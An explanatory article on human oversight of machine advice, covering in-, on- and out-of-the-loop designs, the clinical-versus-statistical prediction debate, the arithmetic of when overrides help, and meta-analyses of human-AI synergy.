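# Human control over machine advice: human-in-the-loop and cyborg decision-making

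## What does it mean to keep the final say over machine advice?

In human-in-the-loop decision-making, a computer system advises and a person decides. The advice may be a score, a recommendation, a draft or an explanation. For example, judges receive risk scores for defendants, radiologists receive suggested readings of mammograms, and welfare agencies receive warnings about suspicious claims. Designs differ a good deal in how much of the decision they leave to the person, and much of the field's vocabulary exists to distinguish them.

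Suppose a welfare officer reviewing a claim for housing support sees a fraud score of 30 out of 100 for the claimant and a recommendation to suspend payment. The officer has the *final say*, which is the formal power to accept, change or reject machine advice before it takes effect. If she pays the claim anyway, that is an *override*. The claimant is the *decision subject*, the person the decision is about.

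Suppose the score is accurate, so that thirty of every hundred claims scoring 30 turn out to be fraudulent. The score predicts fraud, but deciding whether to suspend payment also requires a view of how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability of fraud, *L* the loss from paying a fraudulent claim and *H* the harm of suspending an honest one. Suspending does less expected damage than paying only when *pL* exceeds (1 − *p*)*H*, which means when *p* exceeds *H*/(*H* + *L*). If cutting off an honest tenant is three times as bad as paying a fraudster, the threshold is 0.75 and the officer should pay a claim scoring 30. An agency that weighs the two mistakes the other way round has a threshold of 0.25 and should suspend the same claim. (Phoning the claimant first may be better than either option.) The recommendation on the officer's screen therefore already depends on somebody's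 view of *H* and *L*, even if nobody at the agency wrote it down.

The officer can misuse the advice through *over-reliance*, following it when it is wrong and she could have done better, or *under-reliance*, rejecting it when it is right. Psychologists link these errors to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on machine output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself, and to *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to avoid a machine's advice, especially after seeing the machine err, even when it outperforms people. There are two standards for judging whether the pairing works. *Augmentation* means that the officer does better with the system than without it, and *synergy*, or complementarity, means that the pair does better than either alone. If the officer is right 70% of the time, the system 85% and the two together 80%, the agency has augmentation without synergy and would make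 fewer errors by using the system alone.

### In, on and out of the loop

The officer's daily work depends on where the agency has put her in the decision process. *Humans in the Loop*, by the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), defines a human in the loop as "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision". In the officer's case, the claim goes no further until she acts.

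With a human *on* the loop, the system pays or suspends claims by itself while the officer watches the decisions and can stop any of them. If she does nothing, the decision takes effect, whereas with an officer in the loop the claim waits until she acts. With a human *out of* the loop (Crootof and colleagues write "off the loop"), the system decides and nobody monitors it. The officer may first hear of a case when the claimant calls about a missing payment.

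Agencies can mix these arrangements. Under *deferral*, a rule sends selected cases to a person and the machine decides the rest. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example involving welfare claims in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In its example, a well-designed system picks out claims in which income records conflict with the declared income, alerts an officer and, where necessary, transfers control to her. The EDPS cautions that a system without an explicit handover mechanism may continue processing a case even when it registers high uncertainty.

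Crootof and colleagues call their own definition problematic because it focuses attention on individual decisions, when people also shape algorithmic systems in many other ways. The manager who set the agency's threshold at 25 never sees a claim, but arguably has more influence than any officer over who loses their housing support.

### The officer with ten seconds

The officer might instead have ten seconds for each claim, no access to the file, and a target of agreeing with the system 95 times in 100. Formally, she would still be in the loop, with her name on every decision and the right to override any of them. But she would get through 360 claims an hour with nothing to check the score against, and she would miss her target if she overrode more than five in a hundred. She would have the final say but lack *effective control*, which is the final say together with the time, information,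 skill and freedom needed to use it.

Meeting one of these conditions does not make up for missing another. An officer with an hour per claim can do little without the file, and a skilled officer who has the file may still sign if overrides count against her at her next appraisal. The EDPS argues that operators hold back from overriding because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right, and that complex or specialised data can leave them feeling unqualified to object. Its conditions for effective oversight, as listed by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), include authority to act without fear of repercussions, access to the information needed to evaluate the system's decisions, and suitable intentions and expertise. In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) ties the level of oversight to the risk to people, with more formal and more robust oversight where that risk is high.

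The EDPS calls oversight "effective" when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Effective control, by contrast, describes the officer's position, regardless of how good her decisions are. The two differ because an officer with the file, enough time and the freedom to decide can still turn a correct recommendation into a wrong decision.

In 2017, Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still decided between custody and rehabilitation, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS treats this as automation bias and borrows the term "quasi-automation" for it. Where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants agencies to presume that the system is in effect deciding by itself.

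That seems sensible as a precaution, but a high rate of agreement is weak evidence about any particular officer. An officer who reads every file and agrees with good advice 97 times in 100 has effective control, yet her statistics match those of a colleague who never opens a file. To tell them apart, the agency would have to look at the claims the system got wrong.

Sometimes the people with relevant knowledge don't have the final say. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in England, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's External Advisory Group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

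A person who has the final say without effective control may also be blamed unfairly when something goes wrong. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), which classifies the ways these set-ups fail, traces many failures to technical design and warns against making the human a scapegoat. The writer Cory Doctorow calls a person whom a machine assists a "centaur", and someone in the opposite position a "reverse centaur", a human "conscripted into acting as an assistant to a machine", as quoted by Ethics Unwrapped. The officer with ten seconds fits the second description because the system makes the judgment and she only clicks.

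### Cyborg courts and cyborg consultants

The word "cyborg", originally a being with both organic and mechanical parts, has two separate uses in writing on machine advice. Lawyers apply it to an institution. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, uses "cyborg justice" for hybrid courts in which humans and AI share the work of judging, and she names two structures. In one, the machine assists a judge as a kind of career law clerk, and the judge rules. In the other, a tiered system, the machine rules first on low-level cases and a human hears appeals. For the tiered system, she cites a 2019 press report that an Estonian team was designing a system to give first rulings on claims of €7,000 or less. A court could also combine the structures by having a machine rule first and a machine-assisted judge hear appeals.

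A judge with a machine clerk sees every case, though with the advice already at hand. If the machine makes the ruling and a human judge hears only appeals, a losing party without the money or know-how to appeal is left with a ruling no person has examined.

That first ruling also depends on how programmers translated the law. Crootof recounts an experiment in which groups of coders automated the enforcement of speed limits. For the same driving scenarios, software that followed the letter of the law issued about 498 tickets on average, and software that followed its intent issued 1.5. Anyone reviewing those tickets would start from the coders' choice of how to read the law.

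Courts do have an advantage over cockpits and battlefields, as Crootof points out, because a judge can pause the proceedings. Time need not be the missing condition. She worries more about trust. A judge who trusts the machine too much becomes a figurehead, while one who uses its advice in some cases and ignores it in others may make rulings less predictable than a judge working alone. (Her longer-term concern is that rules become harder to change once they are in code.)

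In research on office work, a cyborg is someone who uses AI in a particular way. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 244 consultants who had access to GPT-4. According to Walsh's *3 ways to use AI*, the consultants, from Boston Consulting Group, had to recommend which of a fictional company's three brands should receive investment. They worked from interview notes and business data and wrote a memo to the chief executive. The researchers recorded nearly 5,000 exchanges with the AI and sorted the consultants by who chose what to do and who chose how to do it.

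Sixty per cent were cyborgs, who decided what to do but let the AI shape much of how they did it. They went back and forth with it throughout the task, splitting the problem into parts, pushing back on answers and pointing out contradictions. Centaurs, 14% of the group, decided both what to do and how to do it, and gave the AI narrow jobs. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, gives the example of a centaur who asked the AI how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. The other 27% (the shares total 101% because of rounding) were self-automators, who left both decisions to the AI, typically by copying all the data into a single prompt. Of these, 44% accepted the output unchanged.

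None of the consultants let the AI choose what to work on while deciding for themselves how to do it. A fraud investigator can easily end up working this way if a system picks the claims and she handles each file as she sees fit. The consultants were free to develop their own style of working with the AI, but the agency largely sets a welfare officer's style, so the typology does not fully apply to public offices.

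Centaurs recommended the right brand most often. Their memos were about as persuasive as the cyborgs' and more persuasive than the self-automators'. Some cyborgs asked the AI to check its own work, which looks like good practice, but its confident defence of a wrong answer convinced them. Centaurs deepened their knowledge of the business problem. Cyborgs got better at working with AI and maintained their business expertise without adding much to it, while self-automators gained neither skill.

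These results don't establish that working like a centaur makes people accurate, because nobody assigned the styles and careful analysts may have preferred to limit the AI's role. There were also only about 34 centaurs.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* provides firmer evidence from the larger randomised experiment behind the typology. On the brand task, 84.5% of consultants without AI were right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had an overview of how to prompt it. The researchers had designed the task so that GPT-4 would struggle without close guidance. The spreadsheet looked complete, but crucial details were in the interview notes.

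The consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, an early model. A current model might well solve the case on its own, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about today's systems. But help from newer models is still not dependable. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models did seven work tasks with how well they assisted a worker on the same tasks. The model that did a task best was also the best assistant on only two of the seven, and on three tasks the unaided worker ranked above every assisted one.

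Candelon and colleagues have the same problem with agreement rates as the welfare agency. A self-automator who accepts the first draft and a cyborg who accepts the tenth can look identical in the data, though only the cyborg checked anything. The arrangements below differ in what they allow a person to do, but none guarantees that the person does it.

| Arrangement | Who sees the case first | Who can stop the decision | What the person sees |
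|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | The machine | The officer, before it takes effect | The advice, and the file if the agency supplies it |
| Human on the loop | The machine | The officer, if she steps in quickly enough | Decisions already on their way out |
| Human out of the loop | The machine | Nobody, before it takes effect | Nothing, unless the claimant complains |
| Deferral | The machine | The officer, in the cases she receives | Selected cases only |
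| Machine as judge's clerk | The machine or the judge | The judge | Every case, with advice |
| Tiered court | The machine | A judge, if someone appeals | Appealed cases only |
| Centaur | The person | The person | The full material, plus answers to narrow questions |
| Cyborg | The person | The person | The full material, and work produced jointly with the machine |
| Self-automator | The person, who passes it on | The person | A finished draft |

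## Why keep a person in the decision when a formula often predicts better?

Leaving the final decision to a person takes time and costs wages, and there has been evidence since the 1920s that it may also make predictions worse. In that decade the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board to predict which prisoners would reoffend after release. He chose 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, scored each one 0 or 1, and added up the scores. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

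Burgess then compared his method with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists for 1,000 men who had come before the board (Recht, 2025, *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*). Predictions that a man would keep to his parole were right 85% and 80% of the time for the two psychiatrists, and 86% for Burgess. Predictions of a violation were right 30% and 51% of the time for the psychiatrists, and 51% for Burgess. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while Burgess made a prediction for every man.

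The American psychologist Paul Meehl generalized such comparisons in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In clinical prediction, a specialist weighs the facts about a person in her head, while in statistical prediction a formula combines them using the record of past cases. Meehl asked which is more accurate when both have the same facts and the question has only a few possible answers, such as whether a parolee will reoffend. He thought clinicians indispensable for open-ended questions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, by Grove and Meehl, reports that about 20 studies existed by 1954 and that clinicians were more accurate than the formula in none of them. One study had credited clinicians with a win, but according to the paper it should have counted as a tie.

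The best-known later tally is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues. It covers 136 studies of human health and behaviour, and on average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. By Recht's account, the formula was better by about five percentage points or more in 46% of the comparisons, the two were within that margin in 48%, and the clinicians were clearly better in fewer than 6%. A second meta-analysis, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, found much the same across 48 comparisons, with 52% favouring the statistical method, 38% comparable and 10% favouring the clinicians.

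The formula matches human judges about as often as it beats them. An agency that cared only about accuracy would still choose the formula, because it rarely does much worse and costs little to run.

### Why formulas do well

According to Kuncel (2013), people gather information well but combine it less well than an equation does. Unlike people, an equation gives each fact the same weight every time. Crootof and colleagues cite a study of juvenile court judges who, on average, gave harsher sentences in the week after the local university's football team unexpectedly lost.

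It is possible to calculate what this inconsistency costs. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical files and 70 of them would succeed on parole. A formula gives each man a 0.7 chance of success. One common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the prediction and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. The formula scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and no other single number would do better for this group. Now take a psychiatrist who says 0.9 on her good days and 0.5 on her bad ones. Her average is also 0.7, but if her moods have nothing to do with which men succeed, she scores 0.25. In general, for a group with success rate *q* and predictions *p* that are unrelated to who succeeds within the group,

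expected Brier score = *q*(1 − *q*) + (average *p* − *q*)² + variance of *p*.

Nobody can remove the first term using the file alone. The second is the error from being too optimistic or too pessimistic overall, and the third is the error from inconsistency. The third term is zero for a formula that gives identical files identical predictions.

Recht generalises the point. If the person and the formula have the same facts and only their average scores count, the best prediction for each group of identical files depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group. The best method is therefore statistical almost by definition. Recht calls the game rigged because the choice of measure determines which kind of method will win.

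His proof concerns the best possible rule, however, and the rule an agency actually uses may be worse. Its rates come from old cases, and populations change. Recht notes that medical risk assessments can stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. Someone has to notice when a rule stops working. That is a reason to employ a statistician to check the system, but it doesn't obviously require an officer in each decision.

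Recht also objects that the people affected by a decision care more about their own case than about the average. I think this is a weak argument about prediction, because a prisoner who cares only about himself is still more likely to get a correct forecast from the more accurate method. The objection is stronger when applied to the rest of the decision. A judge can consider benefits that the score leaves out, such as what a father's release would mean to his children, and no gain in predictive accuracy makes up for ignoring them.

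### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known argument for letting a person depart from the formula. In his example, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will put the chance that he goes close to zero, while a formula that doesn't account for broken legs will still put it at 90%. Crootof and colleagues give a medical example. A system that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that doctors can give blood if necessary. A physician who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions should question the estimate.

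The standard reply is that people see broken-leg exceptions too often, because many facts that feel decisive aren't. Meehl's test was to count how often the clinician is right when she insists that a case is different, and to ignore her if the formula has the better record in those cases.

When a question has only two answers, an override is right exactly when the formula is wrong. Suppose a formula is right in 80 cases out of 100 and an officer overrides it in ten. If three of the ten are real broken legs, she corrects three errors and spoils seven correct predictions, and accuracy falls from 80% to 76%. To break even she needs to be right in half of her overrides. Overrides picked at random would be right only 20% of the time, so she must find the formula's errors at two and a half times the rate of chance. (If one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, the break-even point moves.)

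The studies of clinical and statistical prediction don't settle whether people can improve on a formula by using facts it lacks. Meehl's rules give the clinician and the formula the same facts, so the comparison excludes anything only the clinician knows, such as a broken leg. The evidence counts heavily against an officer who reads the same file as the system and weighs it differently. It has much less bearing on an officer who has phoned the claimant and learned something new. An agency could reasonably ask her to name the fact the system lacks before she overrides it.

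Such facts may be getting rarer. Meehl wrote when machines could read very little, and Recht points out that language models can now process detailed health records. But a model still can't use a fact that nobody has written down.

### When the person has to be right

Accuracy is only one reason to keep a person in the decision. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that lawmakers may have in mind when they require a human in the loop. Only two of them, the corrective and resilience roles, depend on the person outperforming the machine, and even then she needs to do so only in the cases where she steps in.

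In a *corrective* role, the person fixes errors, adjusts a general recommendation to unusual circumstances, or counteracts bias. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud without human involvement. The system sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, then automatically began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who didn't reply. An audit later found that 93% of these automated accusations were wrong. When a human reviewer took part, 44% were wrong. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

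The reviewers probably helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. But a process in which 44 of every 100 accusations are wrong is still terrible, and MIDAS was so bad that even a mediocre reviewer could improve on it. Correcting a good system is harder, because there are fewer errors to find and more correct answers that a reviewer might wrongly change.

In a *resilience* role, the person steps in when the system breaks down, like a pilot who takes over from a failing autopilot. A well-known example is Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning base near Moscow on 26 September 1983. The computers showed that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more, and gave the alert the highest reliability rating. Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that radar operators told him they had registered nothing, but that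 the protocol required him to go by the computer readouts. He phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction, and twenty-three minutes later no missile had landed. Investigators eventually traced the alarm to a satellite, Cosmos 1382, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*.

Petrov doubted the alert because he had heard in many briefings that an American attack would be massive, and five missiles made little sense. Physics Today reports that he also distrusted the satellite system. The clarity of the alert made him suspicious too, since it had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks.

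The episode shows that a person who has a second source of information and is willing to go against instructions can stop a false alarm. It doesn't show how often people do so, because we would also need to know how many officers pass on false alarms and how many would dismiss a real attack. Petrov put the odds at 50-50, and an officer who dismisses alerts at those odds will eventually dismiss a real one. He also believed that his colleagues, all career soldiers, would have raised the alarm. If he was right, the safeguard depended partly on who happened to be on duty.

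His reasoning wouldn't have worked in every case either. The Arms Control Association describes an American false alarm under President Carter in which computers at the air defence command NORAD reported 2,200 Soviet missiles, because software that simulated an attack had somehow got into the live warning system. An officer who trusted only warnings of massive attacks would have believed it. In the Soviet case, the lack of any radar sighting was better evidence, but a designer could have built a radar check into the system in advance.

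Pavel Podvig, who runs the research project Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), thinks Petrov made a good call under stress but doubts that he averted a nuclear war. The popular version of the story depends on the assumption that the Soviet Union was ready to fire as soon as its sensors detected an attack. Chatham House claims only that the alarm could have led to a preliminary command, which would have readied the chain of command for a launch order.

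### When the person need not be right

The other seven roles don't require the person to predict better than the machine, and some don't require her to predict at all.

A prisoner whose parole the board refuses may want a reason that he can accept or contest, and a person who supplies one has a *justificatory* role. Crootof and colleagues point out that she needs insight into how the system reached its result but doesn't need the power to change it. Without that insight, she is only making up a rationale after the fact. A *dignitary* role is about respect for the decision subject. It might justify keeping a human judge at sentencing even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better, whereas nobody owes that kind of respect to an incoming missile. (Whether respect really demands a human decision-maker is a moral question that accuracy figures can't answer.)

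A person in an *accountability* role is there to answer for the result, like a physician who uses diagnostic software but remains responsible for the treatment. That is fair if she has effective control. The technology researchers Elish and Hwang use the term "liability sponge" for someone who is held responsible without that control.

A person in a *friction* role is useful because they are slow. Regulators could require human approval of every high-frequency trade to slow trading down, which wouldn't work if a trader approved them at machine speed. A person in an *interface* role helps others use a system, as a tax adviser does by entering a client's figures into a program and explaining the results. A *stand-in* is there to show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation. An agency would create a stand-in if it responded to a scandal by adding a signature line to its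 form. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are stand-ins.

The remaining role is the "*warm body*", which exists to protect the person's job. A rule that kept drivers in self-driving trucks would do this, though it might also lead to more accidents and more expensive shipping. Professions rarely defend their jobs this openly and tend to say that they are needed to catch errors. Crootof and colleagues object that this argument obscures other remedies, such as improving the software and letting the jobs go, which may be better if errors are the real concern.

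Meehl's findings don't refute any of these seven reasons, but they do show that keeping a person in the decision can make it less accurate. An officer whose job is to explain decisions may also have the power to change them, and she may change correct ones. An agency could take that power away, but then she would be like the clerk at the motor vehicle office who can only tell people that the system has no other option.

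### The Fitts list and the MABA-MABA trap

In 1951 Paul Fitts, writing about air traffic control, listed what humans do best and what machines do best. He judged machines better at routine, repetitive tasks and humans better at improvising. Engineers later nicknamed such lists MABA-MABA, for "Men Are Better At" and "Machines Are Better At". In 1987 the US Department of Defense was still using a version that listed doing many things at once as a strength of machines and reacting to unlikely events as a strength of people.

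Much on these lists is true, but a list of separate strengths can't predict how a person and a machine will perform together. That has to be tested in experiments. Crootof and colleagues describe a *MABA-MABA trap*, in which lawmakers add a person to supply what the machine lacks without asking how the two will work together. Suppose an agency adds an officer because she understands context that the fraud score misses. It is odd to ask her to check a system that the agency bought because it outperforms people. Her job has also changed. She used to work through claims herself, and now she watches for rare mistakes in a stream of mostly correct output, which is hard because people are bad at staying vigilant.

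A sensible human decision can go wrong inside a badly designed system. In 2017 the new navigation system on the American destroyer USS *John McCain* was prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode. On a Fitts list, taking over from unreliable software counts as something humans do best. But he didn't know that manual mode removed several safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering control between stations without realising it. The notice showing which station was steering was in tiny type. During one such mix-up the ship turned unexpectedly, seemed impossible to steer and hit another vessel. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to install a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

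American railway regulators require designers of certain automatic train controls to plan for an operator who forgets things, can take in only a limited amount of information and may come to rely too much on the machine. The design must keep the operator in the loop for at least 30 minutes at a time, warn her before she has to act, and show her what the system has done and why.

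## Do a person and a machine together decide better than either alone?

As the broken-leg arithmetic showed, an officer improves on a machine's yes-or-no decisions only if more than half of her overrides are right. How hard that is depends on how good the machine is. Let *m* be the machine's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that she overturns, and *f* the share of its correct answers that she overturns. Then

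accuracy after overrides = *m* + *c*(1 − *m*) − *fm*.

Overrides help only if *c*(1 − *m*) is greater than *fm*.

A person who catches most of a machine's errors can still lower its accuracy by overturning too many of its correct answers. A fraud system that is right 90% of the time makes 100 errors in 1,000 claims. An officer who overturns 60% of those errors and 5% of the correct answers fixes 60 claims and spoils 45, which raises accuracy to 91.5%. If she catches the same share of errors but overturns 10% of the correct answers, she spoils 90 claims and accuracy falls to 87%.

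Now the agency buys a system that is right 98% of the time. It makes 20 errors, of which she fixes 12, so she improves on the system only if she overturns fewer than 12 of its 980 correct answers. That puts the limit for *f* at about 1.2%. If she still overturns 5% of the correct answers, she spoils 49 and accuracy falls to 94.3%. The agency may not notice the drop, because 94.3% is still better than anything it achieved with the old system.

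The condition is equivalent to *c*/*f* > *m*/(1 − *m*). The right-hand side is the number of correct answers the machine gives for each error, and it rises steeply as the machine improves.

| Machine's accuracy | Correct answers per error | Largest *f* that does no harm if *c* is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 25.7% |
| 80% | 4 | 15% |
| 90% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 95% | 19 | 3.2% |
| 98% | 49 | 1.2% |
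| 99.5% | 199 | 0.3% |

So a better machine needs a more selective person. She can't be selective just by following her own opinion whenever she disagrees with the machine, because then the final decisions are simply hers. Suppose she is right 70% of the time, the system 90%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 340 of 1,000 claims, and the system will be right on 270 of those. She has to find the other 70 without disturbing too many of the 270. (With more than two possible answers it is harder still, since she can replace one wrong answer with another.)

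### Counting overrides in clinics

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a more general version of this condition. If the final decision always follows the person and the machine when they agree, the pair beats both of them if and only if the person is usually right in the disagreements decided in the person's favor and the machine is usually right in those decided in the machine's favor.

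They then looked at seven clinical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the machine's, and made a final decision. In five of the studies, the researchers had simulated the machine's advice. The last two columns below, added up from the published counts, show how often the clinicians were right and wrong when they departed from the advice.

| Task | Clinicians alone | Machine alone | Together | Overrides right | Overrides wrong |
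|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 | 249 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 | 102 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 55 | 25 |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 414 | 702 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 339 | 360 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 546 | 360 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,199 | 424 |

The knee radiologists overturned 66% of the machine's errors, but also 20% of its correct answers. They were therefore 3.3 times as likely to overturn an error as a correct answer. To improve on a machine that accurate, they needed a ratio above 4.1. The endoscopists who examined colorectal lesions overturned only 42% of the machine's errors, but they did improve on its accuracy, because they overturned just 5.5% of its correct answers. Their ratio was 7.6, well above the 2.7 they needed.

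Clinicians and the machine together did better than either alone in three studies, and in all three the clinicians alone were slightly more accurate than the machine. Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the other four a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it. That may happen, but the counts don't establish it, because a stronger machine also leaves people fewer errors to correct and more right answers to override by mistake. If the knee radiologists had overridden the weaker machine in the colorectal study at the same rates, they would have improved on it. The X-ray result, the most striking in the table, comes from only seven orthopaedists and 288 decisions.

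### Two meta-analyses

A much larger body of evidence supports the same conclusion. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the systems predated generative AI. Every experiment measured people alone, the machine alone and the two together. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the machine's input.

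The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted each result into *Hedges' g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction because small samples tend to exaggerate the result. If individual officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of five points in average accuracy. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

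On average, people with a machine did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), which is called augmentation. There was no synergy on average, because the pair did worse than whichever partner was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average combines gains and losses. The pair did better than either alone when people outperformed the machine (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the machine alone when the machine outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). Synergy also varied by task, from −0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options to 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant, but the estimate for creative tasks comes from only 34 results and the true effect could easily be zero.

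One set of experiments in the collection shows the split especially well, because the researchers varied the task but kept the same interface, pool of participants and level of machine accuracy. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the machine alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying images of birds, the machine alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%.

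The machines were equally accurate in both tasks, so the difference in results came from the people. With the birds, they must have corrected at least 17 of the machine's 27 errors in every hundred images. With the reviews, where people alone did barely better than chance, their overrides introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. These two results fit that explanation but don't prove it.

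The method is slightly biased against finding synergy because the pair has to beat whichever partner scored higher. When the two partners are about equally good, that higher score may just be luck. The bias matters little when one partner is clearly better.

The 2024 collection is old by the standards of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describe a system in which AI agents search for studies, screen them and extract the results. By October 2026 the system had gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI and almost none of them in the earlier collection. The augmentation figure was 0.53, close to the earlier one, and the synergy figure was −0.35 (confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

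The synergy figure uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because nobody tested the machine alone for the rest. More than nine in ten of the results therefore don't show whether the person added anything to the machine. The 171 come from 54 experiments, which may be unusual in other ways, and leaving out eight outlying experiments shrinks the figure to −0.20. For the augmentation figure, smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can be a sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

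The AI agents may also have made mistakes. A second agent, built on a different company's model, agreed with 90% of a sample of screening decisions and 83% of decisions about full papers. It also checked the results extracted from 30 papers and found no wrong numbers. The researchers' own checks were small. I still find the agreement between the two meta-analyses fairly convincing, because they cover different studies and different kinds of AI.

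The 2024 analysis and its update differ on explanations. In the 2024 analysis, explaining the machine's advice made no significant difference. In the update, studies with explanations show more augmentation, but the researchers report no such finding for synergy. This could happen if explanations persuade people to accept more good advice without helping them recognise bad advice. But the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and studies with explanations may differ from the others in several ways. The same caution applies to their finding that pairs did better when people and machines divided the work.

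### Is synergy the right test?

An agency that is not allowed to let a machine decide alone needs to know whether its officers decide better with the machine's advice than without it, and on average they do. The finding that the machine alone would be more accurate is of no use to that agency. Synergy, which means that officers and machine together do better than the better of the two alone, matters to an agency that could let either one decide alone.

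Synergy is also a narrow standard. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that two poor judges can achieve it by doing slightly better together, even if the result is still poor. Synergy ignores the size of the gain and the resources needed to achieve it, so a system meets the standard even if it adds only half a percentage point of accuracy and doubles the time per case. A gain in overall accuracy can also hide worse results for one group of people.

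Measuring synergy also requires learning the right answers afterwards. A hospital may eventually get a biopsy result, but a welfare agency that suspends an honest tenant's benefits may never find out it made a mistake if the tenant doesn't appeal.

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. Suppose an officer reviews only recommendations to suspend payment, and cutting off an honest tenant is three times as bad as paying a fraudster. Each correct override prevents three units of harm and each mistaken one causes one unit, so she reduces harm overall if more than a quarter of her overrides are right. If 30 of her 100 overrides are right, the agency makes 40 more mistakes but causes 20 fewer units of harm. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about radiology and bail, where it may be worth keeping people who prevent a few disastrous errors even if they lower average accuracy.

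### Why shared errors limit the gain

A second opinion helps most when it is wrong in different cases from the first. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a machine each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If only one of them examines a patient and flags her, the chance that she is ill is 6.5%. If both flag her and their errors are unrelated, the chance is 83%. But if they misread the same harmless shadows and always flag the same patients, the second flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%.

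In practice, people and machines get some of the same questions wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected human and AI answers to 3,957 questions like those that come up in overseeing AI systems, such as whether a statement is true or an agent's plan is unsafe. Panels of three people were right 62.5% of the time and the AI model Sonnet 65.3%. Someone who always picked the right answer when either had given it would score 78.0%, compared with about 87% if their errors had been unrelated.

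Nobody has such a perfect picker, and giving people the machine's advice seems to lower the ceiling. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, panels without help were right 36.7% of the time. Panels that saw three candidate answers from Sonnet were right only 20.6% of the time. They did better on the questions Sonnet got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed, and someone looking only at that figure would miss the loss of independent judgement. (Shi and colleagues didn't design the comparison to isolate the effect of the advice, so other differences between the panels may have contributed.)

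Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out how much overlap costs. In their model, each judge receives a noisy signal about the right answer, and a judge's strength is how far the signal stands out from the noise. If two judges are equally strong and the correlation between their noise is *ρ*, the best possible combination of their opinions is

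√(2/(1 + *ρ*))

times as strong as either alone. With unrelated noise the pair is 41% stronger, and with identical noise it gains nothing.

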